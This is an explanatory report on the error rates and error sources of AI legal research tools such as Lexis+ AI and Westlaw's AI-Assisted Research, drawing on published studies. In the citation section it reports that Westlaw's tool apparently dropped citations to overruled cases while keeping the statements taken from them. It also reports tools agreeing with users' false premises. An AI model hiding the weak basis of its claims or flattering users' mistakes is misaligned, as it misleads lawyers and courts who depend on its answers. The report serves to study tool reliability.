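# The Reliability of AI Legal Research Tools and What It Shows About Validating AI in Other Fields

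## Legal authority, legal databases and the arrival of AI research tools

An AI legal research tool takes a question about the law in ordinary language and returns a written answer, usually with references to the statutes and court decisions behind it. The large legal publishers began selling such tools in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Until then, lawyers found the law by searching printed volumes and, from the 1970s, online databases as well. The new tools give lawyers a conclusion rather than just documents to read, so lawyers have to decide how far to rely on it.

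A lawyer who misstates the law to a judge can lose the argument, harm the client and face a penalty. The other side has a strong incentive to look for such mistakes, and when a court finds one, it often explains the error in a public ruling. This has made law one of the better fields for studying how often AI answers misstate their sources. The question also matters in medicine, science and other fields where people ask AI what an authoritative text means.

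### What a lawyer looks for

Suppose a man in Ohio files for bankruptcy and asks the court to wipe out his debts. A creditor objects after the deadline, but nobody notices. The debtor fights the objection on its merits, loses, and only then points out that it was late. If the deadline is "jurisdictional", meaning that it limits the court's power to hear the objection, he can raise the point at any stage. If it is an ordinary deadline, he has waited too long.

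His lawyer needs authority, which is a source that a court treats as law or finds persuasive. The Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure set the deadline but leave the question open. The US Supreme Court answered it in 2004 in *Kontrick v. Ryan*, a case with nearly the same facts. It ruled that the deadline was not jurisdictional and that the debtor had lost his chance to invoke it. That is the holding, the ruling on a point of law that decided the case. The rest of the opinion has less force. Judges recount what each side argued and comment in passing on questions the case did not raise, and they do so in the same prose as the holding. A sentence describing the losing side's argument can therefore look exactly like a statement of law.

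*Kontrick* is binding authority for the Ohio court because the Supreme Court's decisions on federal law bind every other court in the country. A decision by a federal court of appeals, most of which cover a group of states, binds only the federal trial courts in its own region. If the Supreme Court had never taken up the question, the lawyer would have looked first for a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. A decision of the Seventh Circuit in Chicago would have been persuasive authority, which the Ohio judge may follow or ignore. Each state also has its own hierarchy of courts, and the state's highest court is the final authority on questions of state law. So before reading any case closely, a lawyer has to know which jurisdiction's law applies and which courts sit above the judge.

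Legal authority depends on date as well as jurisdiction. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state may not put an "undue burden" on a woman seeking an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it overruled *Casey*, and federal courts now apply rational basis review, a far more lenient test. The text of *Casey* has not changed, and many older decisions still quote it with approval, so a reader who had only those documents could not tell that it had been overruled. In a Stanford and Yale test of the leading products, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI presented the undue-burden standard as current law (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2025).

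### The publishers and their apparatus

Lawyers have long paid publishers to keep all this in order. The oldest parts of the service are the published report, a printed series of court opinions, and the citation used to find an opinion in it. *Kontrick v. Ryan* is 540 U.S. 443, which means it starts on page 443 of volume 540 of the *United States Reports*, where no other opinion starts. Anyone with a library or an internet connection can use the citation to find the text in a minute or two, so a citation to a nonexistent case is, in principle, easy to expose.

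In the late nineteenth century, the West Publishing Company of Minnesota began printing the decisions of courts across the United States in uniform volumes. Its editors wrote headnotes, short summaries of each point of law in an opinion, and printed them above the opinion. They also classified every headnote under the Key Number System, an outline of American law that gives each point its own number. A lawyer who has found one useful case can use its Key Number to find others on the same point, from any state, even where the judges used different words. Headnotes can be wrong and have no legal force, so courts follow the opinion instead.

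Lawyers also needed a way to find out whether a case had been overruled. In 1873 Frank Shepard of Chicago started selling gummed slips that listed the later cases citing each decision, for lawyers to paste into the margins of their books. His slips grew into Shepard's, the first major citator, a service that shows whether later decisions or laws have overruled, limited or followed an authority. LexisNexis now owns Shepard's, and Westlaw has a rival, KeyCite. Both put a colored warning next to a case that may no longer be good law. Customers pay mainly for the judgment, made by a person or a program, of whether a later court rejected the earlier case, narrowed it or merely mentioned it.

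Judicial opinions are in the public domain in the United States, and free collections of them exist, but Westlaw and LexisNexis dominate the market because of the editorial material they have added to the opinions and the breadth of their collections. LexisNexis says it holds 200 billion documents and records in its announcement in Legal Futures' *As lawyers face AI switching overload* (2026). Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters (2026), reported revenue of $788 million from legal professionals in the third quarter of 2026, 9% more than a year before. On October 1 it completed the sale of 51% of its print business to funds advised by the investment firm KKR. Thomson Reuters kept the intellectual property and full editorial control, under the terms that The Canadian Press' *Thomson Reuters forms Global Print joint venture with KKR* (2026) reported when the deal was signed.

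Historians and sociologists of science call arrangements of this kind knowledge infrastructures. In *A Vast Machine* (2010), a history of climate data, Paul Edwards described them as robust networks of people, artifacts and institutions that generate, share and maintain knowledge about the world. Bowker, in *Knowledge Infrastructures Learn*, similarly describes a "network of institutions, people, buildings, and information resources". Put simply, a knowledge infrastructure is the people, institutions, records and tools through which a field produces, keeps and checks what it treats as known.

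Legal publishing is a clear example of infrastructure because its parts are easy to identify. Judges produce the holdings, reports and citations make them permanent and findable, and editors and citators track how later courts treat them. This work can never stop because a single new decision may change the standing of hundreds of old ones. People also stop noticing the system, which is the quality that scholars of infrastructure most often remark on. Law students learn citations and citators in their first year, and after that, few lawyers who see a case without a warning sign wonder who checked its status.

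Well before AI research tools arrived, the law a lawyer found depended partly on the database they used. Magesh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that lawyers search differently online than in print, and that competing legal databases return substantively different results.

### Language models and retrieval

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow others. It writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text, and further training makes the result useful as an answer to a question. The model keeps a compressed and patchy trace of the documents it learned from, rather than a library of them.

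Magesh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. So many texts mention the case with its date that a model will very probably give the right year. The training text may have contained little or nothing about an obscure trial court ruling, and the model may then produce a year that only sounds right. Citations are especially prone to this error because they follow a regular form of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page and a year. A model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist, and unless the model is connected to a database, nothing checks the citation against real cases. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, learned this after filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Models have improved greatly since then, and many can now search the web, but a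 model that answers from its training alone still composes citations in the same way.

The publishers' remedy was retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system first searches a collection of documents, and the language model then uses the results to answer the user's question. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. For *Brown*, the system would look up the case in a legal database and supply the date. When Thomson Reuters (2023) introduced its own tool, it said RAG would prevent invented case names and citations by focusing the model "on the actual language of Westlaw content". LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

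RAG helps by giving the user a real document to check the answer against, but it does much less to establish that the document is the right one. Most retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question. *Casey* closely resembles a question about abortion law, and a Seventh Circuit opinion would closely resemble the Ohio debtor's question. A passage can match in wording and still come from the wrong state or decade, or apply only under conditions that the client does not meet. Having the right collection does not guarantee a faithful answer either. Westlaw's tool gave Magesh and colleagues an answer saying that a paragraph of the federal rules makes bankruptcy deadlines jurisdictional. That paragraph does not exist, and *Kontrick* had held the opposite about a related provision twenty years earlier.

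### The products

The first of these products was CoCounsel, which the legal research startup Casetext launched in early 2023, working with OpenAI. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext that same year for $650 million. In October the publisher vLex released Vincent AI, which answered legal questions with links to cases. A week later, on October 25, LexisNexis (2023) opened Lexis+ AI to all its US customers. LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) reported that the product ran on Anthropic's Claude 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 and checked its citations against Shepard's. Thomson Reuters (2023) followed on November 15 with AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw. It also announced a chat interface for Practical Law, its library of practice guides and model documents, and released it soon afterwards as Ask Practical Law AI.

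Most of those names have since changed, as has much of what they referred to. LexisNexis introduced an assistant called Protégé in January 2025, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). It now sells the whole product as Lexis+ with Protégé, "formerly Lexis+ AI". In October 2026 it expanded the product with Shepard's Verify, which helps lawyers assess whether a cited case is still good law, is quoted accurately and supports the point.

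Thomson Reuters' main product is CoCounsel Legal. Its first version, released in August 2025, included Deep Research, an AI agent (a program that plans a task and carries out the steps itself). Deep Research plans its research, runs searches, adjusts as it goes, and writes a report with the arguments on both sides. According to LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Launches CoCounsel Legal with Agentic AI and Deep Research Capabilities* (2025), the company had taught its agents to use Key Numbers and KeyCite, so the new tool relies on an outline that West's editors began in the nineteenth century. Thomson Reuters released a rebuilt version to all US customers on August 20, 2026 (Thomson Reuters, 2026). It runs on Anthropic's software for building agents.

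Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI as they stood in 2024. LLRX rightly urges caution in applying the results to the products of 2026, but only new measurements can show whether the newer versions have lower error rates.

Outside the two big publishers, the best-known company is Harvey, a startup founded in 2022 that sells an AI assistant mainly to large law firms. Harvey started without its own case-law database and agreed in 2025 to use LexisNexis's. That same year, Clio, a Canadian company that makes software for running law firms, bought vLex, the maker of Vincent. Alexi, a Toronto company, was selling AI-generated research memos before ChatGPT existed. Midpage is a younger research startup in New York.

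In 2026 the companies that make general-purpose models entered the legal market. Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counts four legal offerings in five months: Anthropic's in May, Google's in August, OpenAI's in September and Microsoft's in October. Each combines ready-made legal skills with connections to the specialist products that lawyers already use. A lawyer can now ask Claude a question and get an answer that CoCounsel has drawn from Westlaw. Microsoft's legal research partners include Bloomberg Law and several smaller services, but neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis. Two lawyers who ask the same question in different products may therefore rely on different collections of law, with different citators or none.

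The number of lawyers who use these tools is less certain than the marketing suggests. The surveys that Magesh and colleagues collected date from early 2024. At least 41 of the 100 largest US firms had begun using some form of AI, 35% of a broader sample of 384 firms worked with at least one provider of generative AI, and 14% of 1,200 lawyers in the United Kingdom used such tools at least weekly. Use has almost certainly grown since, but the later figures come from companies that sell the tools. Thomson Reuters said in August 2025 that more than 20,000 law firms and corporate legal departments used CoCounsel, including most of the 100 highest-earning US firms. In March 2026 its chief technology officer wrote in *Rebuilding for the Agent Era* (Hron, 2026) that one million users "have access to" the product. By August the company was announcing that one million professionals "rely on" it. Having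 access to a product is a much weaker claim than relying on it, and neither figure counts only lawyers, because Thomson Reuters also sells a version of CoCounsel for tax and accounting.

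## How a legal AI tool produces an answer, and where errors enter

Suppose the Ohio debtor's lawyer asks an AI research tool whether the deadline for objecting to a bankruptcy discharge, the order that wipes out the debts, is jurisdictional. The publisher has already cut its documents into short passages. The software searches for passages that resemble the question, ranks them and keeps the best few. A language model writes an answer from those, and the software attaches citations. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls the main steps chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to an error in a fluent answer that links to a real case.

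The publishers disclose little about how they carry out these steps. LexisNexis has said that every question goes through at least five checkpoints, but it has published few technical details. The steps are easier to see in open systems that researchers have built. The best-documented failures come from the three products that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024.

### Splitting documents into passages

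A court opinion can be dozens of pages long and cover several issues. If the software stored the whole opinion as one search entry, its main themes would obscure the details, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains. Splitting the opinion into short passages also gives the language model less irrelevant text to read. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, built test systems for European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law. They used passages of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each sharing 120 tokens with the next so that fewer sentences were separated from their context.

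Splitting still removes context. A passage that begins "the deadline in subsection (c)" is of little use without subsection (c), and *StrucChunk* (2026) describes how cutting legal text by length separates provisions from what they refer to. A passage can also lose any sign of which document it came from. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, ran an ordinary search over 362 non-disclosure agreements and found that more than 95% of the passages it returned came from the wrong agreement. Non-disclosure agreements are close to a worst case because they are often identical apart from names and dates. Court opinions vary more, though they also repeat much stock language. The researchers reduced the problem by having a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters and adding that summary to every passage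 from the document. Generic summaries worked better than summaries they had designed with legal experts.

A legal AI tool can misstate the law when it takes part of an opinion for the whole, which may explain one of Lexis+ AI's errors. The tool answered that a new Missouri law made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. The description came from the part of the opinion that sets out the facts and analysis, and anyone who read only that part could take it for current law. The model may also have received the ruling and ignored it, since the product does not show which passages the model was given.

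### Searching by words

The older search method counts words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives each word in the question a score for each passage:

score = w × f × (k + 1) / (k × (1 − b + b × L) + f)

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and L is the length of the passage divided by the average length. The weight w measures how rare the word is. It equals log N − log n, where N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The designer chooses the constants k, which sets how much repetition counts, and b, which sets how much the formula penalizes long passages. *Simple, proven approaches to text retrieval* (Robertson and Spärck Jones, 1994) reports that k = 2 and b = 0.75 worked well in large trials. The software adds up the scores of all the question's words and returns the passages with the highest totals.

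Suppose a collection has a million passages and "jurisdictional" appears in 10,000 of them. With base-10 logarithms, w is 6 − 4 = 2. In a passage of average length, one occurrence scores 2, two score 3 and four score 4, so each further occurrence adds less. In a passage twice as long as average, one occurrence scores 1.33. A rarer word such as "dischargeability", found in 1,000 passages, would score 3 for one occurrence in a passage of average length.

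This works well for rule numbers, case names and unusual terms. It does much less to distinguish a statement from its opposite. "Not" appears in almost every passage of any length, so n is nearly as large as N and the word's weight is close to zero. *Kontrick*, which held that the deadline was not jurisdictional, can therefore score about the same as an older opinion that treated such deadlines as jurisdictional. Westlaw's tool retrieved a 1996 bankruptcy court case that *Kontrick* had probably invalidated. Magesh and colleagues think this case was the source of the paragraph the tool invented and attributed to the bankruptcy rules.

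### Searching by meaning

A word count misses passages that make the same point in different words, for example by calling an objection "untimely" instead of "late". Newer systems therefore use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of often a thousand or more numbers. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software turns the question into a vector q and compares it with the vector p of each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

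cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

To get the top half, the software multiplies the first number in q by the first in p, the second by the second and so on, and adds up the results. The bottom half is the length of q times the length of p. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, which the software treats as unrelated. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0.

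Two legal terms can be close by this measure but have little to do with each other in law. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts but whose conduct was still morally wrong. It relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, which is unrelated. They also asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real order of about 900 words that uses the word "judge" nine times and whose plaintiff is William Luther. The researchers attribute this match to similarity between the vectors.

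Real users run into the same difficulty. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool built with New Jersey's public defender office. Prosecutors typically use Rule 404(b) to bring in a defendant's past acts. In a "reverse 404(b)" argument, the defense uses someone else's past acts to show that the defendant is innocent. A search for "reverse 404b" returned only passages about the ordinary rule. The tool relied mainly on vectors and did worst on the short keyword searches lawyers learned to write for older databases, returning unhelpful results for 38% of them.

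Sometimes the question does not name the legal issue. Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI a bar exam question about an airline seeking dismissal of a wrongful-death suit after a plane crash. The tool retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have recognized before searching that the answer depended on negligence law, but the tool probably skipped that step.

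A language model can do some of this work by analyzing the question and adding the likely issues to the search. Stammbach and colleagues tried this with the method law students learn, which is to identify the issue, find the rule, apply it and draw a conclusion. Without further training, the expanded questions improved the results of small embedding models but worsened those of large ones. On 170 real questions from defenders, a small model trained on expanded questions put 36% of the relevant passages in its top five results, almost as many as the best large model's 37%. Even the best model left most of the relevant passages out of the results a busy lawyer would look at.

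The quality of the search can matter more than the choice of language model. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The average share of correct answers ranged from 74% to 94% depending on the embedding model, but rose only from 80.7% to 82.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.2. Poor searches also coincided with more invented facts. The retrieved passages supported 97% of GPT-5.2's answers with the best embedding model and 82% with the worst. The best embedding model comes from the researchers' own company, Isaacus, and they deliberately made the search harder by wording the questions differently from the passages. The size of the gap may therefore not carry over to other collections, but the finding that bad searches lead to invented answers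 is plausible.

### Ranking and filtering

The first search has to be fast because it covers the whole collection. Many systems then use a slower model, called a reranker, to read the question alongside each of the top results and reorder them. Stammbach and colleagues compared six open rerankers with the rule of treating every search result as relevant. Only one reranker beat the rule, and only slightly, until the researchers trained it on the defenders' judgments. The rule was hard to beat because about two-thirds of the results were relevant.

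A legal tool also has to exclude authority from the wrong court or body of law. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, the rule at issue in *Kontrick*, the tool described and cited a case about deadlines in the Tax Court. A tool may also rely on overruled cases. The New Jersey office decided against searching all state and federal case law, partly because its tool could not tell which opinions were still good law. The big publishers have an advantage here because they own citators.

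A citator only helps if the software looks up the right case. The Lexis+ AI answer that presented the undue-burden standard as current law cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey*, but did not cite *Casey* or *Dobbs* themselves. No court had overruled *Reynolds*, and it had a positive Shepard's symbol next to it. A filter that removed every overruled case would therefore have kept *Reynolds* and its account of the old law. This answer came from a trial run before the study began, so the study's figures don't include it.

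Ask Practical Law AI also made this mistake, although its search had found documents with the right answer. It cited three articles for the undue-burden standard, all of which discussed the overruling of *Casey*. One had the words "Overturning of *Roe v. Wade*" in its title. The error therefore came from the language model, not the search. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may follow what most of its training text says instead of the documents it receives. That would fit this case, since American lawyers and judges wrote about the undue-burden standard for thirty years.

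### Writing the answer

The software then gives the model the question and the selected passages. To answer correctly, the model has to work out who is speaking in each passage and what the court decided.

*Robers v. United States* (2014) concerned a man convicted of mortgage fraud. Federal law required him to repay the banks, minus the value of any lost property returned to them. He argued that the houses counted as returned property as soon as the banks took them over as collateral. The Supreme Court disagreed because the property the banks had lost was money. Westlaw's tool presented the losing argument as the Court's holding, stating that *Robers* had established that collateral does count as returned property.

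The tool made similar errors with appeals. In *Doo v. Packwood* (1968), a California trial court refused to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building, and the appeals court reversed. The tool reported the trial court's view as the result. Appeals judges normally describe the decision under review before saying what is wrong with it, so a reversed ruling often appears in the opinion in clear, confident language.

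The operator of the online world *Second Life* announced that it would recognize its users' full intellectual property rights in what they created, and the judge in *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007) mentioned the announcement as background. Westlaw's tool incorrectly attributed this recognition to the court. Magesh and colleagues class this as a simple reading error because the cited passage makes clear that the position was the operator's.

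A model can also misread how one case affects another. The California Supreme Court's decision in *In re Arturo D.* let police search a car for identification papers without a warrant when the driver could not produce any, but the court overruled it in *People v. Lopez* (2019). Lexis+ AI described the *Arturo D.* rule as good law and cited *Lopez* in support. A lawyer who checked only whether *Lopez* was still valid would have found no problem. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested whether language models could name the overruled case in 236 examples of overruling. The models struggled. Some chose a case that the court had only mentioned, some named one overruled case but missed others, and some made up a case.

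Models have improved since these tests. When Butler and Butler used the best embedding model, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 95% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 93%. But their passages came from a manual for judges, whose editors had already separated the law from the arguments. They also wrote each question so that a single passage could answer it. So the results are weak evidence of how often the same models would misread an opinion like *Robers*.

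### Attaching citations

A model can write its citations as it goes, or the software can add them afterwards by matching sentences to documents. Magesh and colleagues found that in a number of answers, Westlaw's tool made a statement that came from an overruled or reversed case but didn't cite the case. They suspect that the software wrote the text first, added citations in a second pass and left out any case that carried KeyCite's red warning flag.

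Their main example is the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing a claim for an equitable remedy, such as an injunction, also decide related legal claims. The tool stated this rule correctly and cited a source, then added an exception without a citation. The wording of the exception appeared in a search result listed below the answer, a 2003 Missouri appeals court decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point.

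The researchers had no access to the software, so this remains an inference, but it fits what they saw. They found no red-flagged case cited in the answers they graded, although some answers discussed such cases without citing them. If the researchers are right, the software had the information that the case was bad law and used it to remove the citation but left the statement in. A lawyer who clicked every link in the answer would have found nothing wrong, because the least reliable sentence no longer had a link or the red flag that came with it. Deleting the sentence too, or showing the citation with its flag, would have been safer.

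### Repeated searches and automatic checks

The 2024 products mostly worked in a single pass, as far as outsiders could tell. Newer ones such as Thomson Reuters' Deep Research plan their work and search several times. For the Ohio question, such a tool could look up the rule, find *Kontrick*, search for later cases about it and then check their status. Some questions can hardly be answered any other way. One New Jersey defender asked whether any published opinion in the state had addressed *Counterman v. Colorado*, a US Supreme Court case. Stammbach and colleagues explain that a system would have to collect every opinion that mentions *Counterman*, check which were published and read those to see whether they actually address its arguments.

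More steps also create more places for errors. The available measurements come from general-knowledge questions, so they show the types of error better than the rates to expect in law. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes a system that checks after each search whether it has enough evidence and searches again if it does not. Of 200 wrong answers, the paper traced 32.5% to the search, 31% to the writing of the answer, and the remaining 36.5% to the added steps. On questions that needed several facts, the step that judged the evidence caused 28% to 32% of the errors.

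*TaSR-RAG* (2026), which presents a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, examined only failures where the search had found the right evidence. In 64.5% of them, the mistake came after search and ranking. Among these later mistakes, 10% began with badly formed sub-questions, and 13% came from carrying the wrong result from one step into the next. A legal tool that misclassified the Ohio deadline as a tax law question at the start could use all its remaining searches to collect tax cases.

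A second model can check the finished answer by comparing each sentence with the passage it cites. This should catch some errors like the *Bragg* one, where the passage contradicts the answer. It would help much less with the *Casey* error, because *Reynolds* did describe the undue-burden standard. Even a check that looked up the standing of the cited case could fail to flag *Reynolds*. Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand partly because the problem in many wrong answers lay outside the cited document.

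Automatic checkers also misjudge the text they are given. Das and colleagues tested one on legal texts and found that it had particular trouble recognizing contradictions, which a checker would need to do to catch the *Robers* error. Butler and Butler had better results, finding that GPT-5.2 was 99% accurate as a grader. But their grader had the correct answer to compare against, which isn't available when a lawyer asks a tool a new question.

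### How often each cause appeared

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or wrongly claimed a source's support. They sorted these answers by the causes that seemed to have contributed. One cause, "inapplicable authority", covers sources from the wrong court, jurisdiction or statute, as well as overruled cases.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
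|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. The figures are shares of each product's errors in 2024, so they can't be compared directly to judge which product had the better search. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about a third of the questions and Lexis+ AI on about a sixth. Poor retrieval therefore contributed to errors in roughly 7% of all Westlaw's answers and 8% of Lexis's, which is nearly the same share. Reasoning errors affected about 20% of Westlaw's answers and 5% of Lexis's, so Westlaw's main weakness in 2024 was how its model read the documents.

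The tools agreed with mistaken users less often than earlier research on chatbots might have suggested. The researchers included 22 questions with a false premise. In one, they asked for a case showing that government negligence can violate the right to due process. Lexis+ AI replied that intentional action can violate it but negligent action cannot, and cited cases. Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer most of these questions, so its low figure is weaker evidence that it can correct users. The Lexis and Practical Law columns each cover only about 35 wrong answers, so the 6% and 3% represent one or two answers each.

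The researchers assigned causes to the errors by comparing each answer with the documents the product listed as retrieved. They could not see which passages the model received or how the software had chosen them. In the Rule 4004 example, the passage may not have shown that it came from a tax case, or the model may have received that information and failed to use it. The publisher would fix the first problem by changing how it splits documents and the second by changing the model or its instructions. An outsider cannot give the model the right passage to see whether the answer improves. Repeating the question may not help either, because the products can word their answers differently each time and the publishers can change the software in between.

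With an open system, researchers can measure each part separately. Das and colleagues combined BM25 search with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and broke its answers into individual claims. The share of claims that matched the reference answers was almost the same for the English data protection questions (45.0%) as for the French civil law questions (43.6%), but the reasons for the mismatches were very different. In English, nearly all the unmatched claims came from relevant passages, and only 6.6% of all claims came from irrelevant passages or had no source, compared with 31.6% in French. The search also found only 65% of the facts needed for the French answers, compared with 83% for the English ones. An engineer would start by improving the search for the French questions, and the way the model selects and uses material from relevant passages for the English ones.

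## What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a lawyer puts 100 questions to a research tool, and it declines to answer 20 of them. Two of its answers cite a case that does not exist. Another 14 cite only real cases but state something false about the law. Eight more get the law right but cite a source that does not support it. The tool's hallucination rate is 2% if only invented cases count, 16% if false statements of law count too, and 24% if unsupportive citations also count. Leaving the refusals out of the total raises the last figure to 30%. Researchers and publishers have used definitions that differ about this much.

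### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues graded each answer in two steps, first marking it correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made an answer incorrect, even if the statement had little to do with the question. An incomplete answer that contained nothing false counted as correct, and an irrelevant answer counted as a refusal.

The study then checked the citations in the correct answers. A grounded answer cites sources that support its main legal statements and apply to the question. A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support the statement or does not apply. An ungrounded answer gives no source for at least one main statement. In the study's example, an answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, in which the Supreme Court recognized that right. The same answer is misgrounded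 if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
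| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it is faithful to the documents the model received. An answer that accurately summarizes an overruled case is grounded in that sense, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded. A developer could therefore report high groundedness for a tool that keeps relying on bad law.

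The scheme is strict in some places and lenient in others. Ten of the questions asked for a citation in the format of *The Bluebook*, the standard American citation guide, and an answer with a year off by one counted as incorrect. Four of Westlaw's 66 hallucinated answers came from those ten questions. But an answer could omit an important exception and still count as correct.

### What the publishers meant

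In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen explained that LexisNexis was promising only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". She added that no AI tool could be fully accurate, and told users to check any citation that came without a link. The promise means that a link will open a real document. That would have kept the invented cases out of the *Mata* brief, but the document may still not support the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would satisfy the promise. They also cite a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, which would break it.

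LexisNexis has since reworded the page, which is still dated May 3, 2024. The new version of *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) calls the citations "verified and reliable" and explains that the software confirms that the cited cases are real. "Reliable" is arguably the bigger claim, because a lawyer relies on a case for a point of law and not just for its existence. LexisNexis (2025) tells users to trust only linked citations, and also to verify each one before using it.

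Thomson Reuters executives have defined "hallucination" in two ways. In a December 2023 press release, one described hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". Two months later, the company's heads of Westlaw product management and of AI appeared on the LawNext podcast episode *Thomson Reuters AI Strategy for Legal* (2024). According to Magesh and colleagues, one of them seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, and treated accuracy as a separate matter. The interview also included the claim that RAG cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero". Under the narrower definition, that could have been true of the Westlaw tool even though it gave false or badly supported answers to a third of the researchers' questions.

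Dahn (2024), the head of Westlaw product management, later proposed replacing "hallucination" with "errors" in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, because people often take "hallucination" to mean fabrication, and customers worry at least as much about real cases that do not fit the question. He divides errors into wrong references in otherwise correct answers, wrong statements in otherwise correct answers, and answers that are wrong throughout. He considers the first two low-risk, arguing that a researcher who reads the cited case will notice that it does not fit, and that a stray false statement usually contradicts the rest of the answer.

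Magesh and colleagues take the opposite view of wrong references, calling them potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. The danger depends largely on whether the lawyer reads the cited case and whether its text reveals the error. A lawyer who read *People v. Lopez* would learn that it had overruled the rule Lexis+ AI cited it for. Reading *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* would help less, because it predates the end of the undue-burden standard. Dahn accepts that checking the cited sources does not always expose an answer that is wrong throughout.

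Thomson Reuters has since adopted a broad definition. Its *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) applies "hallucination" to anything incorrect, incoherent or fictitious that an AI tool confidently presents as fact. One example it gives is citing real cases for erroneous propositions, which it calls as troubling as citing cases that do not exist.

### One answer under five definitions

When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited *Luther v. Locke* (federal trial court for the Eastern District of Virginia, January 11, 2010). According to its answer, the plaintiff had appealed a decision by Judge Ellis but had not pursued the appeal properly.

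The case is real, and the description draws on it. But Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and it is hardly notable because it was unpublished and has been cited only once outside its own litigation. If the tool had replied that it could find nothing about such a judge, the reply would have counted as correct.

| Who uses the definition | What counts | Is the Wilgarten answer a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
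| LexisNexis, of linked citations | A citation to a case that is not real | No. *Luther v. Locke* exists. |
| Thomson Reuters executive, 2024 interview | An invented case, statute or regulation | No. The tool invented no legal source. |
| Thomson Reuters executive, 2023 press release | A plausible response that is completely false | Unclear. The case is real but the claim about its author is false. |
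| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | Confident output that is incorrect, incoherent or fictitious | Yes. It credits a real case to the wrong judge. |
| Magesh and colleagues | A false statement, or a source that does not support the answer | Yes. The answer is incorrect, so they do not grade its citation. |

The question matters in practice because lawyers often read a judge's earlier opinions before appearing in that judge's court. An answer that sent them to another judge's opinions would not count as a hallucination under either of the narrow definitions.

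### Five kinds of citation error

A judge or opposing lawyer who receives a finished brief has the narrower task of checking its citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors found in court filings into five types.

A **non-existent citation** does not lead to any case. For example, a Nevada plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist. This is usually the easiest error to spot, but a search can also find nothing because the database has gaps. In the researchers' test set, 132 correct citations returned nothing on CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions.

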